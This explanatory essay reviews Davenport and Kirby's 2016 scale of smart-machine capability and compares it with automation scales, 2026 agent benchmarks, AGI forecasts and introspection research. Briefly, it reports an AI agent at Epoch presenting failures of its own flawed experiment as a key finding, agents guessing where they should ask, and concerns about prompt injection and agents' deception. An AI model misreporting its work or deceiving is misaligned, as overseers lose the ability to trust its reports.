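# Davenport and Kirby's Levels of Smart Machine Capability

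## The 2016 article and its four levels of machine intelligence

*Just How Smart Are Smart Machines?* is a five-page article by Thomas H. Davenport and Julia Kirby in the Spring 2016 issue of *MIT Sloan Management Review*, a magazine for managers. They sort the artificial intelligence that companies could buy at the time by how independently a product worked and what kind of task it did. They define a "smart machine" as any software or robot that does work people used to think only humans could do. They call everything they sort "cognitive technology", which was then the business term for AI and analytics tools. Their scale of intelligence has four levels. At the lowest level, a machine informs a person, who then decides. The highest level is a self-aware machine, which nobody had built.

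Davenport was a professor of information technology and management at Babson College in Massachusetts. According to Babson's *Faculty & Advisors* page, he pioneered the concept of "competing on analytics" in a 2006 article and a 2007 book. He also co-founded the International Institute for Analytics, which reposted the 2016 article, and has advised Deloitte's analytics business. Kirby worked at accounting, computing and consulting firms for sixteen years before becoming an editor at *Harvard Business Review* in 2000, according to her European Forum Alpbach profile. She left for Harvard University Press in 2016.

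The article came between two other joint works by Davenport and Kirby. The first, *Beyond Automation*, appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in June 2015. It opens with Yuh-Mei Hutt, who headed a business in Tallahassee, Florida. After hearing of an Oxford University study on automation, she wrote that the idea of half of today's jobs vanishing had changed her view of her children's future. Davenport and Kirby proposed treating that threat as an opportunity for augmentation, in which people and machines improve each other's work, rather than automation, which replaces people.

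Their book, *Only Humans Need Apply*, came out on May 24, 2016, and its second chapter has the same title as the article. The book describes three eras of automation, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016) summarizes in its account of a talk by Davenport. Machines first took over exhausting physical labor, then routine office and service work that programmers could write down as rules, and had now begun to take over the decisions of knowledge workers.

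In the article, Davenport and Kirby take that third era for granted. They mention the recent films about scheming robots and economists' worry over mass unemployment, then report that the managers they talk to expect neither soon. These managers expect computers to help their staff but do not know what form the help should take. Davenport and Kirby ask which tools the managers should be "applying now, monitoring closely, or helping to build".

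Davenport and Kirby classify every tool by how autonomously it can apply its intelligence and by the type of task it performs. At the low end of autonomy, a machine responds to human queries and instructions. At the high end, which they call still theoretical, it formulates its own objectives. The task types are analyzing numbers, analyzing words and images, performing digital tasks, and performing physical tasks. They regard real-world tasks as harder for machines because the inputs are broader. The four levels of autonomy and four task types form a matrix of sixteen cells, each containing either a technology or the words "Not yet".

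### The four levels

Underwriting, the work of deciding whether to insure an applicant and at what price, is one of the article's examples and can illustrate all four levels. The system and figures used here are invented. A bakery applies for a year of fire insurance. The insurer's records suggest a 2 percent chance of a claim in the year and an average claim of $40,000, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800. The insurer adds 25 percent to cover its costs and profit, which makes the price $1,000.

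Level one, support for humans, is what the computer industry had called decision support for decades. The machine receives a question or an instruction, along with data, and returns information or a recommendation, and a person decides. The article's example is Watson, IBM's system for answering questions from large bodies of text. Davenport and Kirby write that most people "assume" Watson will recommend and a human will make the final decision. This describes how people use Watson and leaves open what it could do if they let it. They do not say whether a machine at this level improves by itself. In the bakery's case, the software works out the $1,000 and shows it to an underwriter, who quotes $900 because she happens to know that the bakery has just replaced its old ovens.

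The second level is repetitive task automation, in which the machine makes the decision. Davenport and Kirby call this a relatively small step from the first level. It works best in structured settings, where the inputs arrive in a known form. The machine typically follows fixed rules or algorithms, so it does not improve on its own, and people monitor the results and fine-tune the algorithms. The article's examples are insurance underwriting and financial trading.

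Suppose the insurer now has a rule that any bakery with sprinklers and no claim in five years gets a policy for $1,000, and the software issues it without anyone reading the application. Then bakery fires become more common, and the true chance of a claim rises to 3 percent. The expected loss is now $1,200, so the insurer loses an average of $200 per policy before its own costs, and it will keep losing money until a person notices and rewrites the rule. Davenport gave underwriters roughly this job in *Only Humans Need Apply*, his slides for an October 2016 lecture in Queensland. Some would become experts in the rule-based tools and modify them when necessary. Others would oversee the whole portfolio of risks and watch for signs that the rules or models needed to change.

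Level three, context awareness and learning, covers two abilities. A context-aware machine continuously receives data about its situation, such as the place, the time or who the user is, and takes account of it in real time. A learning machine improves as it receives more data, user feedback and new text. The article's example is a recommended route to work, which depends on the hour, the traffic and whether the driver prefers highways to back roads. Davenport and Kirby expected learning to be useful where results are measurable, such as in stock trading, driving times and medical diagnosis.

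Davenport and Kirby never say who decides at level three, though in the route example it is plainly the driver. For the bakery, a level-three system would re-estimate the chance of fire with each new claim. If its estimate rose from 2 to 3 percent, its price would rise from $1,000 to $1,500 without anyone changing a rule. It might also use that day's fire reports, which could show that the building next door burned down last night.

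Level four, self-awareness, had no examples outside fiction. A machine at this level would be aware of itself and form its own objectives. Davenport and Kirby thought that general intelligence, the ability to work at or above human level across many kinds of task, might eventually follow, some decades away. A self-aware underwriting system told to price fire insurance might conclude, without prompting, that the insurer should stop selling fire insurance, or it might take up a goal unrelated to insurance. Davenport and Kirby don't explain what self-awareness would add to underwriting beyond the power to choose goals, and they give managers no test for recognizing it.

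### One scale or several

A scale should measure one thing, with more of it at each step. Davenport and Kirby introduce theirs as a measure of autonomy, and the step from support to repetitive automation fits because the decision passes from a person to a machine. The next step, to learning and awareness of context, is different because these concern how a machine arrives at its output, and a machine can have plenty of both while a person still makes every decision. The last step adds self-awareness and the ability to form one's own objectives. Forming objectives is a kind of autonomy, perhaps the most complete kind. Self-awareness isn't obviously a kind of autonomy, since a system could pursue goals it chose without being self-aware, or be self-aware and still do as it is told.

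On a charitable reading, each step up the scale from level two removes people from one more job, and "autonomy" is a fair word for that. At level two people stop making the individual decisions. At level three they also stop maintaining the rules, because the machine updates itself, and at level four they stop setting the goals. This is probably the best reading of what Davenport and Kirby had in mind, and it gives the levels a sensible order.

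The article's own examples don't fit a single scale, because a machine can rank low on one property and high on the other. A driver who gets a recommended route still makes the decision, although people no longer do the maintenance. Watson is harder to place. The text uses it to illustrate support for humans, at level one, but the matrix two pages later lists it under context awareness and learning, at level three. Both placements are defensible, because Watson advised people and also improved as it took in new material.

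Automated trading shows the reverse. The 2016 article places it at level two because the algorithms are typically fixed. *People and Machines*, a later article that Davenport co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review, uses automated trading as the example of a system that works without any human involvement, within carefully prescribed guidelines. By autonomy alone, a level-two trading program therefore ranks well above a level-three route planner.

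Two systems at level three can carry very different risks. For example, two insurers might both own the learning version of the bakery system, but one has an underwriter approve every quote while the other lets the software issue policies overnight. At the second insurer, a bad batch of claims data can change thousands of prices before anyone arrives at work.

Engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, contains the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer decides everything and ignores the human. In between, the computer may suggest a single option, carry it out if the human approves, allow the human a limited time to veto it, or act first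 and report afterwards.

All ten levels concern how a person and a computer share control of a decision, so the scale comes much closer than the 2016 scale to measuring one thing. It is also far finer where a manager might want detail. A system that waits for the underwriter's signature can go wrong in different ways from one that gives her an hour to object, but Davenport and Kirby's scale has no level between "a person decides" and "the machine decides".

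Even a single scale of ten levels proved too simple. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each. They wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Designers were to judge this first by the effect on the performance of the people involved, then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

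The underwriting system at level one would then get a profile instead of a number. It would rate high on acquiring information, because it pulls the claims records itself, high on analysis, and low on decision. It may also rate high on action, if it prints and mails the policy as soon as the underwriter agrees. Watson becomes easier to classify too, since it was strong on analysis and left the decision to people. The four classes have no place for learning, which Davenport and Kirby did recognize and the older engineering scales were not built to show. A manager ought to ask whether a machine changes its own behavior after the company has bought it.

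Business writers have long used scales that combine several properties. James Bright's 1958 scale of mechanization also does this, running from the bare hand through power tools to machines that anticipate what is needed. Samothrakis (2018) extended Bright's scale in *Viewpoint*.

Writers on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, have since explicitly separated autonomy from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not be closely tied to capability. In its running example, developers can set an agent at any of five levels of autonomy by changing what the user has to do, while the model, tools and user request stay the same. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large company, rates each agent on what it is technically able to do and on how much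 autonomy the company allows it. The capability rating informs the permission but does not determine it. Davenport and Kirby's habit of combining capability and autonomy persists, however. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

The 2016 article can be defended on the grounds that a manager choosing software doesn't need a precise measure of machine intelligence. Davenport and Kirby call their framework simple, and a rough ordering may be enough for their question. In 2016, rules engines were mature products that did not learn, learning systems were newer and needed more care, and self-aware machines were not available to buy. A manager who read the levels as "buy now", "try out" and "ignore" would have been roughly right, and a ten-point scale from undersea robotics would have been little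 help in setting a budget.

That reply works for deciding when to buy, but it doesn't support Davenport and Kirby's other promise, that the framework will reveal how far machines could perform a given task autonomously. A manager can't judge that without knowing who decides, and Davenport and Kirby don't specify who does at level three.

### What the article rests on

Davenport and Kirby worked mainly from conversations and company examples. They cite managers they talk to, without saying how many, and representatives of several companies that use automated systems to buy and place digital advertising. They quote Mike Rhodin, a senior vice president at IBM Watson, who told them that Watson could not think on its own. They also describe products from two smaller vendors, Digital Reasoning Systems, which sold software that analyzed bank employees' messages for signs of fraud, and IPsoft, which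 sold an automated agent that interpreted what customers said and, where possible, did what they wanted.

People who buy and sell software are a good source on what is on the market and what customers worry about, but a weaker one on how well the software works. Vendors in particular have reasons to describe it favorably. Davenport and Kirby ranked IBM's best-known product on a scale of autonomy with self-awareness at the top, but IBM itself was wary of the word "autonomy." The magazine reprinted the article in *Strategies for AI and Cognitive Tools* (2016), a special collection that also has an essay by Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive. She wrote that nothing in cognitive science or its applications implies sentience or autonomy, and that the aim was to augment human intelligence.

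Davenport and Kirby tested no systems and report no scores for accuracy or error. They also give no rule for assigning a product to a level, which may be why Watson appears at two of them. The one case study they cite dates from April 2015 and concerns Telefónica O2, the second-largest mobile carrier in the United Kingdom. O2 had automated more than 160 process areas with robotic process automation, software that follows set rules to operate other programs through their screens as a clerk would. The return over three years was between 650 and 800 percent, or a gain of £6.50 to £8 for every pound invested. This is a strong financial result for one company's investment in level-two software, but it doesn't measure the software's intelligence.

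## What machines could and could not yet do, task by task

Davenport and Kirby filled eleven of the matrix's sixteen cells with existing technology and wrote "Not yet" in the other five.

| Task type | Level 1: support for humans | Level 2: repetitive task automation | Level 3: context awareness and learning | Level 4: self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing numbers | Business intelligence, charts and other visual displays, analysis that tests a hypothesis | Analytics built into operations, scoring, management of models | Neural networks and other machine learning | Not yet |
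| Analyzing words and images | Recognition of characters and speech | Machine vision, image recognition | Natural language processing, including IBM Watson | Not yet |
| Performing digital tasks | Software for managing business processes | Robotic process automation, rules engines | Not yet | Not yet |
| Performing physical tasks | Equipment that people operate from a distance | Industrial robots, collaborative robots | Autonomous robots and vehicles | Not yet |

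Four of the five blanks make up the self-awareness column. The fifth is for office software that could take account of its situation and learn. This blank is stranger because Davenport and Kirby listed self-driving vehicles, even though they counted physical tasks among the hardest for machines.

### Numbers, words and images

Work with numbers had changed the most since it began. At level one, an analyst forms a hypothesis, runs software on rows and columns of data, and interprets the results. At level two, the company builds the analysis into the systems that run its operations. For instance, a card issuer's model might estimate the probability that each payment is fraudulent, and the system would block any payment above a cutoff. This is faster because nobody has to interpret the individual results. At level three, machine learning produces the model, which used to require a human analyst.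 All of this was established practice in 2016, and the row needs little correction today.

In the row for words and images, the entry for image recognition and machine vision is doubtful. Davenport and Kirby put both under repetitive automation, where machines follow fixed rules. That level suits machine vision, which factories had used for decades to locate parts and read bar codes by matching geometric patterns, but not recognizing faces or assessing the damage to a crashed car. Davenport and Kirby attribute those abilities to machine learning and neural networks, and add that the most capable learning systems make better decisions with more data, which is level three by the article's definitions.

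Davenport and Kirby put neural networks that analyze numbers at level three, even though a company can train one once and run it unchanged for years, making it as fixed in use as any rule. A company can do the same with an image classifier, so this can't justify putting image classifiers at a different level, and one of the two placements has to change.

Watson gets more attention than any other product in the article. Davenport and Kirby call it the first tool to "understand" text well enough to answer detailed questions. It and its competitors sorted words into parts of speech, picked out the key names and facts, and mapped how these were related. That made them useful where text was too plentiful and changed too fast for any person to keep up with. Watson could not deal with structured numerical data or make predictions, and it was poorly suited to applying rules, so it could do very little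 of the work in the rows directly above and below its own.

Cancer medicine seemed a good match for smart machines because oncologists have so much to read. Davenport and Kirby report that two hospitals, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston, were taking a "moon shot" approach with tools like Watson. In the same magazine collection, IBM's Ginni Rometty called cognitive oncology a reality and said the technology was reaching more than 20 hospitals in China.

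The MD Anderson project failed. Davenport and Rajeev Ronanki reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018 that the hospital had put the project on hold after spending more than $62 million and had not yet used the system on patients. Meanwhile, the hospital's IT department had more success with modest projects, such as recommending hotels to patients' families. IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm in 2022.

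Watson's cell was still accurate, since the product existed and did answer questions from text. But a name in a cell showed only that somebody sold the technology, not that it could do a particular job. Watson was the most prominent name in the matrix, and it turned out to be a poor guide to where a hospital should spend its money.

### Robots and driverless cars

Davenport and Kirby were more skeptical about robots. Companies installed about 225,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2014, more than a third of them in the car industry. These machines traditionally needed a lot of programming and had to work apart from people for safety. Newer "collaborative" robots could work beside people, who could program them by moving the robots' arms.

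Davenport and Kirby cite Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, as a cautionary case. In 2011 its founder said he would replace one million workers with one million robots within three years. Foxconn found that building smartphones with robots alone was much harder than he had suggested. For the new iPhones of 2015, it planned to add about 10,000 robots and hire more than 100,000 people. The matrix lists industrial robots, a level-two technology, as available, but they still couldn't do most of this job.

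The level-three entry, autonomous robots and vehicles, is harder to accept because the matrix presents it as an existing capability, which conflicts with the article's text. Davenport and Kirby write that robots which run by themselves have limited ability to respond to unexpected conditions. They also write that robots will be able to learn and sense context, which are level-three abilities, "in the future."

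Autonomous vehicles existed as prototypes. In October 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, alone through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel, but the public could not buy or hail such a car. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, and it has since expanded to more. Its cars still operate only within service areas that Waymo has prepared. Autonomous vehicles were at least four years early for a list of what managers could use, but including them was a good guess about what would work next.

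### Why the digital cell was empty

According to Davenport and Kirby, automating an administrative task required someone to express the logic of the decision as business rules, and software to move each case through the necessary steps. A rules engine is a program that stores and applies such rules. Robotic process automation (RPA) applies them across several programs. Banks used RPA to replace lost cash cards, insurers to process claims, and IT departments to fix simple faults. O2's large returns came from this kind of work.

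In an invented example of the method's limits, a company's software robot compares each supplier's invoice with the original order and pays if the totals match. The company orders 500 chairs at $20 each, for $10,000. The invoice is for $9,400, and the supplier's email explains that 30 chairs were broken in transit. A clerk would read the email, see that 30 × $20 = $600 accounts for the difference, and pay. The robot compares only the totals, so it stops without paying.

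A programmer could add a rule for broken goods, then others for late deliveries, discounts and changed addresses. But these circumstances can combine. Ten circumstances that can each be present or absent produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and someone has to make sure the rules handle all of them sensibly. The explanation also comes in ordinary English, which no simple rule can interpret reliably. Rometty argued more generally in her essay that programmers cannot write code that anticipates every permutation.

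This probably also explains why automated driving got ahead of automated office work. Driving is a single task with a few controls, and it is valuable enough for companies to spend billions of dollars automating it. Office work consists of thousands of small tasks in different programs, and hardly any of them would repay that investment alone. The cell could not be filled until there was a system that could attempt all of them.

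### How AI agents fill it

AI agents built on language models are that kind of system. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model receives an image of the screen or data from a program, chooses an action such as a click or a command, receives the result, and chooses again until it judges the job finished. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to navigate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. Franzen (2026) points out in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that developers don't have to build a connection to each application.

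Like an agent, RPA worked through other programs' screens, but a programmer had to work out the steps in advance for the cases he could think of. An agent works them out during the job, based on the specific request, such as an email about broken chairs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling out online forms and updating customer records among the model's uses, and says the model asks the user a question when the answer could change the outcome.

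The blank cell required both context awareness and learning, and agents are much stronger on the first. They can take account of a new message or an unexpected screen. Whether they learn is less clear, because most learning happens when the developer trains the model, before the customer uses it. Correcting an agent doesn't retrain the model. There are partial substitutes, such as Astra's ability in OpenAI's coding tool to keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work. On a strict reading of the 2016 definition, agents have filled about half of the cell, the context awareness that RPA lacked.

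Davenport later co-wrote *The Five Levels of AI Agents* (Bornet, Wirtz and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the book *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that sets out a scale for these systems, from basic rule-following to sophisticated autonomy. SoBrief's summary of the book compares the scale to the levels of self-driving cars and describes its lower levels. At level 0, people do everything. Level 1 is automation by fixed rules, including RPA. Level 2 adds machine learning and language processing within rigid limits. At level 3, agents plan and adapt within a defined field but still need people to intervene.

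RPA has dropped from level 2 in 2016 to level 1, and the cell that was blank in 2016 roughly matches the book's level 3. The new scale has no obvious place for a system that only advises, such as Watson at the hospitals. It tracks autonomy more consistently than the old one, except at level 2, which is still defined by the technology inside the product.

### How well agents do the work

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent filing an expense claim has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement website, find the right amount in messy receipts, and respond to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. It also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, so agents can receive a partial score as well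 as a pass or fail for the whole task.

The best agent in June 2026, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 percent but completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. On an earlier version of the test, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, the same model scored 83.5 percent. Longer tasks are harder for agents because errors accumulate. If an agent had a 95 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, it would pass all of them only 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25 percent of the time.

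By September GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6 percent, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI used only tasks that work without internet access, so the score isn't strictly comparable with the 54.8 percent. It isn't comparable at all with the 20.6 percent, which counts only completed tasks.

Machines have improved faster at office work that crosses several programs. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, drew tasks in areas such as sales, finance and human resources from real workflows on Zapier, a service that connects business software. An agent has to find the right functions in each program, follow a policy document and write correct data to every system. The programs are simulations, and an agent succeeds if their final state passes fixed checks, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The best score in April 2026 was 9.9 percent, according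 to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). Less than five months later, Astra scored 41.4 percent.

That is a very quick improvement, but more than half of the workflows are still wrong. Results also vary a lot with the choice of tasks. In May, *SaaS-Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) tested agents on professional workflows in online business software, and the strongest model completed fewer than 4 percent from start to finish.

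The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that somebody once paid a professional to do. It has 240 projects across 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered, and the agent passes only if its work is at least as good, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out. Eight months later, in mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That is a rise from 6 projects to about 39.

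Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean full automation of a profession. Epoch AI, the research organization they work for, later tested agents built on six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

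The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. They had already dropped the task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the standard.

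The remaining failures are mostly lapses of attention and judgment rather than wrong clicks. On OSWorld 2.0, agents lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. At Epoch, Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An RPA robot would have stopped long before that point, and a stopped robot is easy to notice. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, likewise writes that the gaps in the best models are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

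### Davenport and Bean's forecast

In January 2026, before most of these tests, Davenport and Randy Bean, an adviser to large companies, wrote in *Five Trends in AI and Data Science for 2026* that agents "just aren't generally ready for prime-time business". They cited experiments at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University in which agents made too many mistakes for any process involving a lot of money. They also worried about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, and about agents' tendency to deceive. They had predicted the rise of agents a year earlier, and admitted that they had underestimated both the hype and the problems.

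Companies can keep a person in the loop to catch the mistakes, but MIT Sloan's *Action items for AI decision makers in 2026* notes that this undermines the productivity agents are supposed to bring.

Davenport and Bean nevertheless expected agents to handle most transactions in many large-scale business processes within about five years. They noted that their forecast was more optimistic than that of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who predicted ten years.

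The 9.9 percent score on AutomationBench three months later suggests that their assessment of the present was right when they made it. It is less certain now, though Epoch's results still support it for work that nobody checks. There has been quick progress on some of their worries. In OpenAI's test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22 percent for its previous model to 2.4 percent for Astra.

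The five-year forecast is easier to meet than the benchmarks might suggest, because most transactions are routine. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and 9,000 of them are straightforward. An agent that processed only those would handle 90 percent of the transactions, even if it failed at everything resembling the OSWorld expense claim. The error rate matters more at that volume. If the agent got 1 percent of the straightforward invoices wrong, the company would make 90 bad payments a month and would need a way to find them that cost less than the clerks it had replaced.

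## Self-awareness and the forecast for general intelligence

Davenport and Kirby write that self-aware machines with objectives of their own exist only in fiction. They expect computers to reach general intelligence through "substantial self-awareness". They say "even the most optimistic experts" put general intelligence three to four decades away, or between 2046 and 2056, counting from 2016. They name no expert and cite no survey for this forecast.

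Davenport and Kirby's statement about fiction was true in 2016, as far as anyone could tell, but their statement about experts was wrong, and they could have checked it.

### What experts expected in 2016

In the best-known survey of the time, the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but had published a short version in 2014, so the results were available when Davenport and Kirby wrote.

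Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it put some people off. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. They gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a machine would exist, or ticked "never". The table shows the median years.

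| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
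| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

About half of the respondents therefore thought the machine was more likely than not to exist by 2040, six years before Davenport and Kirby's range begins. Among the most cited authors, the median was 2050, in the middle of the range. The forecast Davenport and Kirby attributed to the optimists was roughly what a typical expert thought.

More optimistic forecasters gave much earlier dates. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, predicted human-level AI by 2029 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028.

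The mix of respondents is a good reason to distrust the survey's overall median. Only 29 of the 170 were leading AI researchers, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and 72 came from conferences for people who wanted to build general intelligence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, shared this doubt and sent his own survey to 193 fellows of the main American association for AI in March 2016. He worded his question differently, so the results are hard to compare, but the two sets of answers look similar if his question corresponds to the one about a 90 percent chance.

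Another 2016 survey of AI researchers gives Davenport and Kirby more support. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the survey's respondents put the 50 percent date at 2058, and that a new group asked in 2019 put it at 2060. But these dates, too, are for each group as a whole, and the most optimistic respondents would have given earlier ones.

This matters to a manager even though no 2016 budget depended on whether the date was 2040 or 2050. Davenport and Kirby's wording implied that no informed person expected general intelligence any sooner, but about half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of it by 2022.

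### Expert forecasts in 2026

Ten years later the experts disagree even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what a standing panel predicted in April and May. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

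The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 25 percent chance by 2039. Treating these medians as one person's forecast gives overall chances of 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median date of 2047.

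In 2013, the most cited authors also predicted 2050, but for a less capable machine. Theirs would be as good as a typical person in most professions, while the 2026 panel had to imagine one that beats nearly everyone in every desk job. The matching dates therefore don't show that expert opinion stood still. Small changes in wording greatly change the results of such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and a median more than 69 years later for the "full automation of labor."

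Recent forecasters have also tended to expect slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Two of Todd's own forecasts were much too slow.

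The Institute's panel had the same trouble. It predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were between three and four hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model from Anthropic.

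At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast on November 10 that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent. The forecast could move back again, since one report moved it this far, and METR said the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the surprise was in the same direction as most of those Todd counted.

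Davenport and Kirby's dates may still be right. The panel's median falls inside their range, but that range no longer counts as optimistic.

### Depth and breadth

Mathematics has produced the largest surprise. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent.

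According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A proof by itself shows depth in one subject. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. People can use the same large language model to work on mathematics, write software, answer customers and fill in expense claims. One system can now attempt almost any task that a person can do at a computer, which nothing on sale in 2016 came close to doing.

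General intelligence also requires the system to do those tasks well. A proper test would sample many occupations and hold the machine to the standard of a competent worker in each. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to such a test, and the best agent in mid-2026 passed only about one in six of its projects. That is far below the panel's definition of AGI, and also below Müller and Bostrom's, which is easier but does not exempt physical work. AI that solves famous open problems in mathematics but fails most freelance jobs is hard to place on a scale that ends with general intelligence.

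Davenport and Kirby's proposed route to general intelligence also looks doubtful. AI became much broader because developers trained large models on a wide variety of text and tasks. They did not have to make the models self-aware first, and whether the models have become self-aware in the process is a separate question.

### Can a machine report on itself?

Self-awareness can mean consciousness, which is having experiences from one's own point of view, or a working ability to represent and reason about oneself, such as knowing what one doesn't know. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) review research on the working ability and set consciousness aside because nobody has a convincing test for it. They give the example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that monitors the vehicle and reports faults. The car has information about itself, but the monitoring is passive because the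 subsystem cannot use what it finds to change how the car drives.

A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence of even functional self-awareness. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not they have corresponding internal states. A report would count as evidence if it changed when the model's internal state changed and the model could not have produced it by reading its own earlier output.

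In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for introspective awareness at Anthropic. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Lindsey recorded them as the model read a passage in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for a comparison passage. The difference was a numerical pattern for "all caps". He added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

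Sometimes the model answered that it did detect an injected thought, and that the thought was about loudness or shouting. It answered before the injected pattern had affected any of its visible words, so it could not have identified the thought by rereading them. When Lindsey injected the concept at the right strength and place in the network, the two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named it about 20 percent of the time.

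In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. He then repeated the test but added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, and the model said it had chosen the word. Apparently its answer depended on earlier activations that represented what it had been about to write, and changing them could make the model wrong about its own intention.

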